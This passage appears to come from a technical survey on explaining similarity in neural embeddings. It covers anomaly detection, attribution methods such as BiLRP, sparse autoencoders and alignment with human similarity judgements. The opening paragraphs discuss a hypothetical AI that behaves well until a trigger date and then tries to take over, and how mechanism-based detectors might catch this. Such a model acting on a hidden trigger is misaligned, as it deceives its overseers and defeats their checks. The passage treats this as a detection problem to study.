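All of these methods need a standard for deciding when two processes are the same. Filan raised a problem with this by imagining an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. One could say that the system follows the same rule throughout, so its mechanism never changes.

Xu replied that any explanation of the system's good behaviour in training must rely on the date always being before day 50. That explanation stops applying on day 50, so the detector should flag the change. He acknowledged that, by this standard, the detector could also flag a harmless system the first time it receives the date 2024, if all its training took place in earlier years.

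Describing mechanisms more broadly would avoid that false alarm but could miss the takeover. Someone learning chess has to think about new things, such as tempo and position, but may still reason in the same general way. Filan argued that if this counts as the same mechanism, then waiting for a chance to take over and taking it might also count as the same mechanism. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

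The difficulty resembles Goodman's point that a claim of similarity must specify in what respect things are similar. Xu's partial answer is to ignore how the diamond stayed in place and compare only how it leads to the sensor reports. Filan pointed out that someone would still have to find that part of the process inside a network, which may be as hard as identifying mechanisms in general.

Christiano's version depends on a similar choice about which parts of an explanation one may remove. In the Alignment Research Center's account, removing a part should be like dropping a term from a sum. If one could include or exclude individual cases at will, one could make an explanation fit or fail to fit any new input, and the test would be useless.

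Keenan and colleagues' method makes "same mechanism" measurable, but their results depend on the measure used. Averaging the correlations over all trusted pictures scored 0.976 on traffic signs and 0.784 on Tiny ImageNet. A version that also compares the sizes of the changes in loss and uses the best-matching class scored 0.939 and 0.914, so neither measure was better on both data sets. The researchers could check which measure worked because they had planted the backdoors. Someone looking for an unknown mechanism would have to choose a measure without that check.

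Even with an agreed definition, two mechanisms might be impractical to tell apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. Some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, but repeating the test with other values of a will never separate them. Better tests can separate them, though there is no obvious way to derive those tests automatically from this one.

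Christiano hoped that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms could be told apart efficiently. He gave about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He added that counterexamples are hard to judge because "distinct mechanisms" is vague, and people can redraw the categories to avoid them.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that nobody has yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly set the problem aside while they work on explaining why models do well in training.

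## How to find out why two inputs are judged similar

An investigator can find out why a particular match occurred without a general definition of "the same mechanism". In the politician match, they can change the gallery, the encoder or the photograph and see whether the match persists. These checks are quick, so they come before any that require access to the network's internals.

### Looking beyond the first neighbour

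A single neighbour resembles the new photograph in many respects, so almost any explanation fits it. Looking at the 50 nearest neighbours rules out some explanations. If they show many different people at lecterns, the scene probably accounts for the match. If they show the same politician at rallies, on a beach and in his garden, his identity matters more. If they are mostly collages and joke pictures of unrelated subjects, the encoder may be responding to the look of an edited photo.

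Any such count needs to be compared with how common the feature is in the whole gallery. If 2 percent of the gallery's pictures show a lectern, 50 chosen at random would include about one, so 40 among the first 50 neighbours is strong evidence. If 80 percent show one, a random 50 would also include about 40, so the count is no evidence.

The next step is to change the gallery. Suppose the investigator removes every picture of the politician, and another speaker then ranks first with a score of 0.59, just below the politician's 0.60. This would mean that the politician's identity contributed very little to the match. Adding pictures that the gallery lacks, such as three-legged people at lecterns and three-legged people in fields, also helps. If the gallery never contained another three-legged person, the original match is weak evidence of how the encoder treats legs. Running a few unrelated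 photographs through the same search will show whether the politician's photograph is a hub.

Neighbour lists can't distinguish the effects of properties that always occur together in the gallery. If every picture of the politician shows him at a lectern, his face and the lectern explain the ranking equally well.

Changing the encoder shows whether the match depends on one kind of training. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines two pictures of garbage trucks with several encoders. CLIP's similarity score relied on a written logo in the corner of both pictures, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two self-supervised encoders, relied on the trucks themselves. If the politician match appears in CLIP but not in DINOv3, caption training is a likely cause. If it appears in both, the cause could still differ between them, as it did for the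 trucks.

### Changing one property at a time

To separate the leg from the setting, the investigator can edit the photograph. The following test is invented. It uses four versions of one picture, in which the man has two or three legs and stands either in a plain setting or in a suit at a lectern. The numbers are cosine similarities to the average embedding of many photographs of the politician:

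| Setting | Two legs | Three legs | Effect of the leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Suit and lectern | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Effect of the setting | 0.27 | 0.28 | |

On average, the leg adds 0.015 and the setting adds 0.275, about 18 times as much. The leg adds 0.01 more when the man wears the suit, but that difference is too small to interpret from one set of pictures.

Averaging the embeddings of many photographs of the politician keeps the result from depending on any single photograph. It also raises the cosine, because averaging removes much of what varies from one photograph to the next. If each embedding has length one and their average has length 0.8, a cosine of 0.60 with the average corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.48 with the individual photographs. The 0.60 in the table should therefore not be compared with a score from an ordinary search.

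The test explains why the man is close to the politician, but the politician's rank also depends on how close the other possible matches are. The investigator should therefore compare the same four pictures with the average embedding of other speakers. If the setting adds 0.275 to that similarity too, it explains why a speaker ranked first but not why this particular speaker did. Comparing the pictures with the average embedding of other three-legged people would show whether the third leg brings the man closer to them. Because the suit and the lectern changed together, separating their effects would take eight pictures instead of four.

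Adding a leg also changes the picture in ways unrelated to anatomy, such as covering part of the floor and adding a dark vertical shape. Control edits of the same visual size, such as adding a folded umbrella where the leg would be, can be used to measure how much such changes move the embedding. Suppose 20 control edits each shift the cosine up or down by about 0.01. A shift of 0.015 from adding the leg in a single photograph could then easily be chance. The same average shift over 25 photographs would be much harder to attribute to chance, which would typically move that average by only 0.01/√25 = 0.002.

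*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes sparse images that have no recognisable content but still retrieve chosen targets in both DINOv3 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. These images are very unlike ordinary photographs, and an umbrella is unlikely to have such an effect by accident. But they show that a visually tiny change can move an embedding a long way for reasons a person would not see.

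A more ordinary danger is that editing leaves traces. An image generator asked to add a leg often redraws the whole picture, which can alter its grain and sharpness. If only the three-legged versions have gone through the generator, the apparent effect of the leg includes the effect of those traces. That could matter here, since one part of CLIP responds to signs of digital alteration. To remedy this, the investigator can give all four pictures the same history by adding a third leg to the two-legged versions and removing it again, then saving and resizing every picture in the same way.

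Even a careful set of edits tests only the properties that someone thought to change. If the match depended on the colour of the curtain behind the lectern, the table would show this as an effect of the setting.

### Why a similarity needs scores for pairs

Attribution methods can suggest properties that nobody thought of. They calculate how much each part of the input contributed to a network's output. For a classifier, the result is often a heat map over one picture. One map is not enough to explain a similarity, because a lectern in the new photograph raises the similarity if the gallery picture also has one, but may do nothing otherwise.

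Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, show this with the simplest possible encoder, which multiplies each input by a fixed table of weights. If wᵢ is the effect of input part i on the embedding, the dot product of two embeddings is:

s(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xᵢyⱼ

Every term contains one part of x and one part of y, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of parts. A pair contributes if both parts are present and the encoder responds to them in related ways.

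Deep networks are not this simple, so Eberle and colleagues developed a method called BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from one number in the network's output. Suppose a unit k has relevance Rₖ. LRP divides this among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed to it:

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ aⱼρ(wⱼₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢρ(wᵢₖ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of a lower unit and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k. The function ρ(w) = w + γ max(0, w) increases positive weights by an amount set by γ. With γ = 0, a unit with relevance 6 whose value came from contributions of 4 and 2 passes back 4 and 2. LRP repeats this for each layer until it reaches the pixels.

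BiLRP runs LRP once for each number in each of the two embeddings. It then multiplies the results for each pair of parts and adds them up over the embedding's h numbers:

R(i, j) = R₁(i)R′₁(j) + R₂(i)R′₂(j) + … + Rₕ(i)R′ₕ(j)

For an invented example with two numbers, let the new photograph have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the politician's (1, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.8. Suppose LRP traces the new photograph's numbers to the lectern as (0.7, 0.2) and to the man as (0.1, 0.4), and traces the politician's to the lectern as (0.9, 0.1) and to the person as (0.1, −0.1). The pair scores are then:

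| New photograph | Politician's lectern | Politician himself |
|---|---|---|
| Lectern | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Three-legged man | 0.13 | −0.03 |

The four scores add up to 0.8, and the two lecterns account for most of it. The negative score means that the two figures slightly reduce the similarity.

Working through every pair of pixels directly would be impractical. A 128-by-128 picture has 16,384 pixels, so there are about 268 million pairs between two such pictures. BiLRP needs only 2h runs of LRP. Researchers then group the pixels into larger patches.

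Explanations are hard to check because usually nobody knows the right one. Eberle and colleagues therefore trained a small network to count the matches between two random sequences of six digits, a task where the right explanation is the list of matching digits. BiLRP came closer to that list than three simpler methods did. The next closest was BiLRP with γ set to zero, which added some spurious negative scores.

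They then applied BiLRP to VGG-16, an older image classifier. For two pictures of birds, it traced the similarity largely to the eyes. For another pair, it showed the classifier matching a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In a third, the similarity came from a small white calf at the edge of one picture, though a person looking at the pictures alone would probably have attributed it to the two large animals.

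The explanations also showed that, for faces, similarity in the last layer before the classifier depended only on small areas such as the eyes or nose, while an earlier layer used more of the face. Eberle and colleagues so suspected that the last layer had kept too little information to identify people. On photographs of 605 people, a simple classifier scored 62 percent with the earlier layer and 19 percent with the last one.

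Pair scores can still misrepresent the network. They are guaranteed to add up to the similarity in networks of simple units without constant terms, but most real networks have such terms. The scores also depend on choices such as γ. Integrated Jacobians are an alternative that measures how each embedding changes as the input moves away from an uninformative reference. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses them with CLIP. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that both methods end in the same kind of multiplication, but they obtain the factors differently, so they can disagree about the same match.

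One way to test an explanation is to alter the parts with the highest scores and check whether the similarity changes as expected. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024), Vasileiou and Eberle did this for pairs of sentences and concluded that BiLRP accurately identified the most relevant interactions between words. Other methods calculate the scores from such changes. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) hides different sets of image parts and words and scores pairs of them from the resulting similarities. In the simplest form, a pair's score is the similarity with both parts visible, minus the similarity with each one alone, plus the similarity with neither. This requires no gradient or propagation rule, but an image with parts hidden may be as unlike the encoder's training images as a badly edited one.

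A map of pair scores shows which regions contribute to the similarity score, but not which features in those regions matter. A high score for the politician's chest could be due to the suit, the tie or a campaign badge.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Explanations are useful even when a match looks correct, because a model can give the right answer for an irrelevant reason. Researchers name such models after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for such cases in encoders trained without task labels.

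Their medical example combines 2,597 chest X-rays of people without COVID-19, from the US National Institutes of Health, with 535 X-rays from an online collection that included COVID-19 cases. They trained a classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and captions. The classifier was 88.6 percent accurate, counting the two classes equally. But all its errors were on the online collection, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the healthy cases.

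BiLRP suggested a reason by tracing much of the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 X-rays to written annotations in both images. The pairs did belong together, but a model that relies on the writing would also judge annotated X-rays of healthy people to be similar. The test set had only 25 healthy X-rays from the online collection, so the 40 percent amounts to 10 images. The two pairs shown are too few to establish how often PubMedCLIP relies on writing.

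Larger tests on ImageNet support the finding. A classifier using CLIP's embeddings told eight kinds of truck apart with 85.0 percent accuracy on the original pictures and 80.5 percent after the researchers added a logo to every picture. Accuracy barely changed for SimCLR (74.8 to 74.5 percent) and stayed at 80.2 percent for Barlow Twins.

For pictures of fish, BiLRP showed that all three encoders responded to the people, often anglers, and hardly at all to the fish. On a rebalanced set in which every picture contained a person, accuracy dropped from 83.1 to 75.6 percent for Barlow Twins and from 82.2 to 78.6 percent for SimCLR. Pictures with people may be harder to classify, since an ordinary classifier also lost 2.0 points, but that explains only part of each drop.

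Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these tendencies more to the training method than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of one picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops. Writing and faces help CLIP match pictures with captions. Faces and any lettering on the lectern are therefore among the first possible causes to check for the politician match.

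Their other cases concern detectors that look for manufacturing defects. One of these, D2Neighbors, is a nearest-neighbour detector that compares the pixels of a product photograph with those of photographs of intact products. On five kinds of product, including bottles and toothbrushes, it had an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

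A version of LRP showed that the scores came mostly from the defects, but partly from fine grain in the background. To test whether the grain mattered, the researchers shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths it out. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, points out that cleaner pictures can lead such a detector to classify every product as normal.

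Suppose, for example, that a detector flags any product scoring above 10, and that the grain adds 8 to every product's score and a defect adds 4. An intact product scores 8 and a defective one scores 12, so the detector flags only the defective one. If smoother pictures reduce the grain's contribution to 3, the defective product scores 7 and the detector misses it.

PatchCore, which compares embeddings of image patches instead of pixels, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 under the same change. An encoder therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so someone investigating the politician match should check that the gallery and the new photograph were shrunk with the same software. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it examined was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, and that those reasons differed between detectors. Combining several detectors reduced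 the effect.

### Splitting a cosine into a sum

Attribution divides a similarity score among parts of the inputs. One can also divide the score among directions in the embedding. For embeddings of length one, the cosine similarity is the sum u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ. Applying the same rotation to both embeddings changes these products but not their total, so the task is to find a rotation that makes each product interpretable.

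Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, use independent component analysis (ICA). They centre and whiten the embeddings, rotate them to make their coordinates as statistically independent as possible, and divide each embedding by its length. They name each axis after the words that score highest on it.

The main example uses embeddings that represent each English word as 300 numbers. The cosine similarity of "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485. On an axis labeled [spectrum], the two words have the values 0.535 and 0.554, so this axis contributes their product, 0.296, or 61 percent of the total. The next largest contributions are 0.030 from [chemistry] and 0.022 from an axis of function words. For "ultraviolet" and "spacecraft", whose cosine similarity is 0.260, the largest contribution is 0.155 from [space].

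Axes can also contribute to the cosine by chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated that with d numbers per embedding, the product on one axis typically varies by about 1/d, or 0.0033 here. The contributions of [spectrum] and [chemistry] are both larger than chance would explain under a strict test that corrects for checking 300 axes at once. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gives the same total cosine but spreads it over many axes that are hard to interpret.

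For the politician match, such a sum might include 0.30 from an axis for public speaking, 0.05 from one for formal clothes and 0.001 from one for unusual bodies. But whitening changes the cosine, as in the example where it replaced the politician with another three-legged person. The sum therefore explains the similarity of the whitened embeddings, which may rank the gallery differently from the search that produced the match.

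A list of the top axes can also look more complete and more sensible than it is. The five largest contributions to the similarity of "ultraviolet" and "light" add up to 0.369, and the other 295 axes contribute a net 0.116, almost a quarter of the total. One of the top five is an axis called [boxing], which suits "light" as a weight class but explains nothing about ultraviolet.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

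ICA finds at most as many axes as the embedding has numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an embedding into simpler features, can find many more. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained one with 30,000 features, at most 64 of them active for any image, on vectors from CLIP's last layers. The features don't fully reproduce each vector, leaving a remainder that the paper calls ε.

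To measure how much a feature matters for a match, Dreyer and colleagues estimate from a gradient how far CLIP's image-text similarity would fall if the feature's strength were zero. If a feature of strength a and direction v adds directly to an embedding x, and the other embedding t has length one, the estimate is:

a [v · t − s(v · x)/‖x‖] / ‖x‖

where s is the current cosine. The same formula works for two images, and it has a surprising consequence. Suppose the cosine is 0.6, and a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with one photograph and 0.2 with the other. The bracket is 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.16. Both photographs have the feature, yet it lowers their similarity, because it takes up much more of one embedding than of the other. A list of shared features is therefore not a list of causes.

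When Dreyer and colleagues deleted features in order of estimated importance, CLIP's similarity fell faster than when they deleted them at random or ranked them with the "logit lens", a common shortcut that uses a feature's direction but not its strength. Across several CLIP models, they found hundreds of features with surprising influence, linked to written words, ambiguous words and peculiarities of the data. They flag a feature if its importance for an image is more than three standard deviations above its usual level. An investigator could use the same rule to find which features matter more for the politician match than for other matches between speakers.

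The features still need names, which *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) describes as a separate step. A method called SpLiCE avoids this step by starting from words. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it, SpLiCE takes CLIP's text embeddings of a list of concepts as the columns of a table D, and looks for weights c that make the following as small as possible for an image embedding a:

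‖a − Dc‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The second term keeps most of the weights at zero, so the result can be read as a short list of words. These words can come only from the vocabulary, so if "extra leg" isn't there, the list will either omit the leg or include it under a different term.

All of these methods leave part of each embedding unexplained. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) measures how much by the cosine between each embedding and its reconstruction from concepts. The cosine rises as the number of concepts grows, and for the same number it is lower for the larger of two CLIP models. At a cosine of 0.9, the missing part of an embedding of length one still has a length of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. If the missing parts of two photographs' embeddings pointed the same way, they alone would add 0.44² = 0.19 to the similarity, more than ten times the effect of the leg in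 the two-by-two test.

The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares runs that differ only in their random starting point, and finds that their features agree less as the number of features grows. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), 657 of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. Both results come from language models, but they are a reason to train more than one autoencoder before attributing a match to a single feature.

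An autoencoder can also miss meanings that influence the score. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example from text search that pairs a question about Karl Marx's theory of profit with a passage on surplus value. A plain autoencoder found only vague shared features, such as one for explanations of economic theory. They then trained small networks to estimate, from a passage's embedding, the embeddings of its summary, its likely uses and questions it could answer. With these extra embeddings, they found shared features for surplus value and income distribution that were inactive in the passage's original embedding.

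The extra networks learned from text written by a language model, so they might have added a connection that the search engine never used. Removing the features from the original embedding would show whether they did.

### Removing the suspected feature

Cai, Bai and colleagues removed the directions of the shared features from each passage's original embedding, left the query's embedding unchanged and recomputed the cosine. They did this for seven collections of text. The cosine fell on average in all seven, and by more than when they removed the same number of features chosen by the plain autoencoder. As a control, they removed features that the passage had but the query did not, and the cosine rose. The shared features therefore influence the score as a group, though the test doesn't show that each feature's label is accurate.

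For the politician match, the investigator could subtract a suspected "lectern" direction, as Deng and colleagues subtracted the direction of the unrecognisable faces. Suppose the new photograph has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction, the politician's photograph 0.6 and a picture of another three-legged person 0.1. With invented starting scores, the results are:

| Test | Politician | Other three-legged person |
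|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Lectern removed from the new photograph | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Lectern removed from all photographs | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Removing the lectern direction from the new photograph alone changes its nearest neighbour, but removing it from every photograph does not, because that also shortens the politician's embedding, and dividing by the shorter length raises his cosine similarity again. In both tests the lectern accounts for most of his lead of 0.20, but reporting only the new ranking would make the first test look like a success and the second like a failure.

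If a program removes a feature by replacing the embedding with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, it also discards the remainder ε, and that loss alone may change the rank. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which studies language models, avoids this by setting the chosen features to zero, reconstructing the vector and adding the original remainder back. For comparison, it also removes random sets of the same number of features that are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

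Such controls can change the conclusion. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tests ways of deleting unwanted information from document embeddings. Choosing autoencoder features by their relation to that information worked only modestly better than choosing them at random, and the method as a whole did not consistently beat removing the same number of principal components. The results depended more on how much of the embedding the researchers altered than on which features they chose. If the politician is no longer the closest match after 30 "lectern" features are removed, the investigator should check whether removing 30 other features has the same effect.

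Researchers can also intervene earlier in the network. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the trucks with added logos rose from 80.5 to 85.0 percent, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed about the same, at 85.2 percent. They also blurred the photographs slightly before the defect detectors scored them. With the new shrinking method, this raised the F1 score of D2Neighbors from 0.80 to 0.93 and that of PatchCore from 0.85 to 0.96. These are the strongest results in their study, because they confirmed the explanation's predictions about which changes would help.

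A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. If the politician still ranks first without the lectern direction, the lectern may be irrelevant, or the flag and the microphones may carry the same information. Removing all three directions together would test for this redundancy, but it would also alter more of the embedding.

If the politician drops out of first place and another speaker replaces him, some of what the speeches have in common is still there. If an ordinary man in a field replaces him, the setting did cause the original match, but the third leg still has too little weight to bring up other three-legged people.

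## Comparing the network's similarity with human judgement

Removing the lectern direction can show why the politician ranked first, but researchers need a large collection of human similarity judgements to check whether people would have ranked the photographs the same way.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one that fits least well with the others. Their choice also shows which two they find most alike. Nobody tells them which features to compare, so their answers reflect the ones they weight heavily by default.

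The THINGS data set contains 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people, who judged photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, one photograph per kind. These photographs can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the answers cover fewer than one in 200 of them.

An encoder can do the same task. A program computes the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs, finds the most similar pair and picks the remaining picture as the odd one out. Suppose the similarity is 0.6 between the three-legged man and the politician, 0.4 between the three-legged man and a bather with three arms, and 0.3 between the politician and the bather. The program then picks the bather, though many people might pick the politician.

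Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. A perfect score is impossible because people disagree. If 60 percent of people pick the same picture from a triplet, a model that always gives one answer can match at most 60 percent of them. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit for THINGS at 66.67 percent.

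Encoders fall well short of this limit. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) tested three CLIP encoders, which scored between 46.7 and 52.8 percent. The smallest scored highest, even though one of the larger encoders was trained on the same data.

Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give an example of the disagreement. Asked to choose the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most image models pick the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as background colour and texture. The politician match could have a similar cause.

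### Changing the large-scale arrangement

Ordinary training leaves much of the arrangement of embeddings undetermined. According to the 2023 study, a classifier's loss does not directly reward placing tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons, and a contrastive loss hardly changes when a group of embeddings already far from all the others moves.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the THINGS answers to improve this arrangement without retraining the encoder. They replaced each embedding x with Wx + b, where W is a learned table of weights and b a learned vector. If S_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j after this change, the probability that a and b are the most similar pair among i, j and k is:

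p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

The alignment loss is the average of −log p over the pairs that people chose. For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If people chose the second pair, the loss is 1.41, and training adjusts W and b to make that pair more similar.

The researchers first minimised this loss with only a penalty on large weights, which they call the naive transform. It matched people better but scrambled the local neighbourhoods: only 12.2 percent of ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour. Their improved version, gLocal (for "global-local"), minimises:

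(1 − α)L_alignment + αL_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

L_local increases when a picture's close neighbours change. The last term pulls W towards cI, which multiplies every number in the embedding by the same constant c. The settings α and λ control the balance between the three terms. With gLocal, 76.3 percent of the pictures kept their nearest neighbour.

The results for a large CLIP encoder show why this matters:

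| Measure | Original | Naive transform | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection, AUROC | 0.902 | 0.928 | 0.952 |

Few-shot accuracy here is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on five labelled examples per category. The anomaly detector used the five nearest familiar pictures, where one class of a data set counted as familiar and the others as anomalies. For all three CLIP encoders in the full comparison, gLocal raised average few-shot accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points and the anomaly detector's average AUROC by 0.019 to 0.050.

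As a control, the researchers fitted the transform to answers that deliberately differed from people's. This either changed nothing or made performance substantially worse, which suggests that the human judgements themselves caused the improvement. But gLocal did not consistently help encoders trained to classify ImageNet. The researchers suspect that those embeddings lack some concepts people use, which a linear transform can't restore.

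The largest gain in anomaly detection came from a test in which the detector was given examples of three kinds of thing from a broad category, such as three kinds of flower. It then had to accept two other kinds from that category as familiar and flag everything outside it. The large CLIP encoder's AUROC rose from 0.737 to 0.871. This complicates the case for using gLocal to find unusual bodies, because the transform helped the detector treat new members of a broad category as familiar, whereas finding the three-legged man requires it to flag an unusual member.

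### AligNet

The 1,854 THINGS pictures are too few for retraining a whole encoder. According to Lampinen and Greff, large models quickly overfit to them and lose much of what they had learned. Google DeepMind's AligNet, published in *Nature* in November 2025, avoids this problem by using one model to generate training data for others.

The researchers began with a SigLIP encoder and fitted a linear transform to the THINGS answers, much as in gLocal. They also used a statistical model of how uncertain people were about each triplet, so that the transform would learn probabilities instead of single answers. The result, called the teacher, matched people's choices 61.7 percent of the time.

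The researchers then used the teacher to group more than a million ImageNet pictures into clusters. They generated 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to estimate how likely people would be to pick each picture. Finally, they retrained several other encoders, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty that kept the students' weights close to their original values.

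To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out answers, called Levels, from 473 people. The triplets covered broad differences between categories, fine differences within a category, and category boundaries, where two of the pictures show the same kind of thing. The table gives the range of scores across encoders:

| Triplets | Original encoders | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
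|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine differences | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Some students scored higher than the agreement among people, because the correct answer was the one that most people gave. If 60 percent of people pick the same picture, a typical person matches the majority 60 percent of the time, but a model that always picks that picture is right every time. These students therefore predicted the majority's answer better than a typical participant did, but they did not necessarily understand the pictures better.

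The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Muttenthaler and colleagues describe an encoder that had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, the encoder placed lizards closer to other animals. In general, pictures of the same kind of thing moved closer together, and pictures from very different categories moved apart.

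AligNet also improved classification. When classifiers had one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and data set. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Gains in classification are only indirect evidence about novelty detection.

### Does more agreement always help?

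Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image models that already agreed with people to different degrees, rather than improving one encoder's agreement. They used more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They predicted a U-shaped relationship, in which models with high or low agreement learn better from few examples than models in between.

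Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat than to a car?" Suppose the student's embeddings give the opposite answer with probability ε. With logarithms to base 2, the useful information in each answer is:

C = 1 + ε log ε + (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)

If ε is 0.1, each answer carries about 0.53 bits, so the student needs roughly two answers for each bit of information. If ε is 0.4, it needs about 34. At 0.5 the answers are useless. At 0.9 they are as useful as at 0.1, because if most answers are known to be reversed, the student can reverse them back.

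The experiments produced the predicted shape. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared the five models that agreed most with people, the five closest to average and the five that agreed least:

| Test | Highest agreement | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

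The experiments match the theory only loosely. The theory predicts the worst performance when the student gives the opposite answer half the time, but the middle group in the experiments was the models closest to average, whose answers may not have been near that point. The type of network may also explain part of the pattern. All the models from one family, BEiT, had very low agreement with people but learned well from few examples, and nothing suggests that they did so by reversing human judgements.

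A model's agreement with human similarity judgements predicted about 20 percent of the variation in how well it learned from a single example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked least like the pictures that people had judged. High agreement therefore seems useful for ordinary photographs, but a model can perform well without it.

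### Do networks converge on one standard?

If capable networks converged on the same similarities without any human judgements, there might be a common standard that no designer had to choose. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a convergence close to this, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the hypothesis that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from images and others from text.

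Huh and colleagues compared image encoders with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours with an image encoder and its caption's ten nearest with a language model, then counted how many items were on both lists. The overlap tended to be larger for stronger language models.

Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with much larger galleries. For the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the overlap fell from 13.5 percent with 1,024 items to 0.8 percent with 15 million. The single nearest neighbour was the same for both models in 5.8 percent of cases with the small gallery and 0.1 percent with the large one. In a large gallery, the image encoder's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

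The ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 percent of a gallery of 1,024 items but less than one in a million of a gallery of 15 million. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that at least part of the drop occurs because agreement in the larger gallery is measured over much shorter distances. Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the gallery. They add, however, that pairs of image encoders and pairs of language models still agreed strongly in the larger galleries, so the drop is not just an effect of the measure. Images and text seem to share broad categories but not the fine arrangement of items within them.

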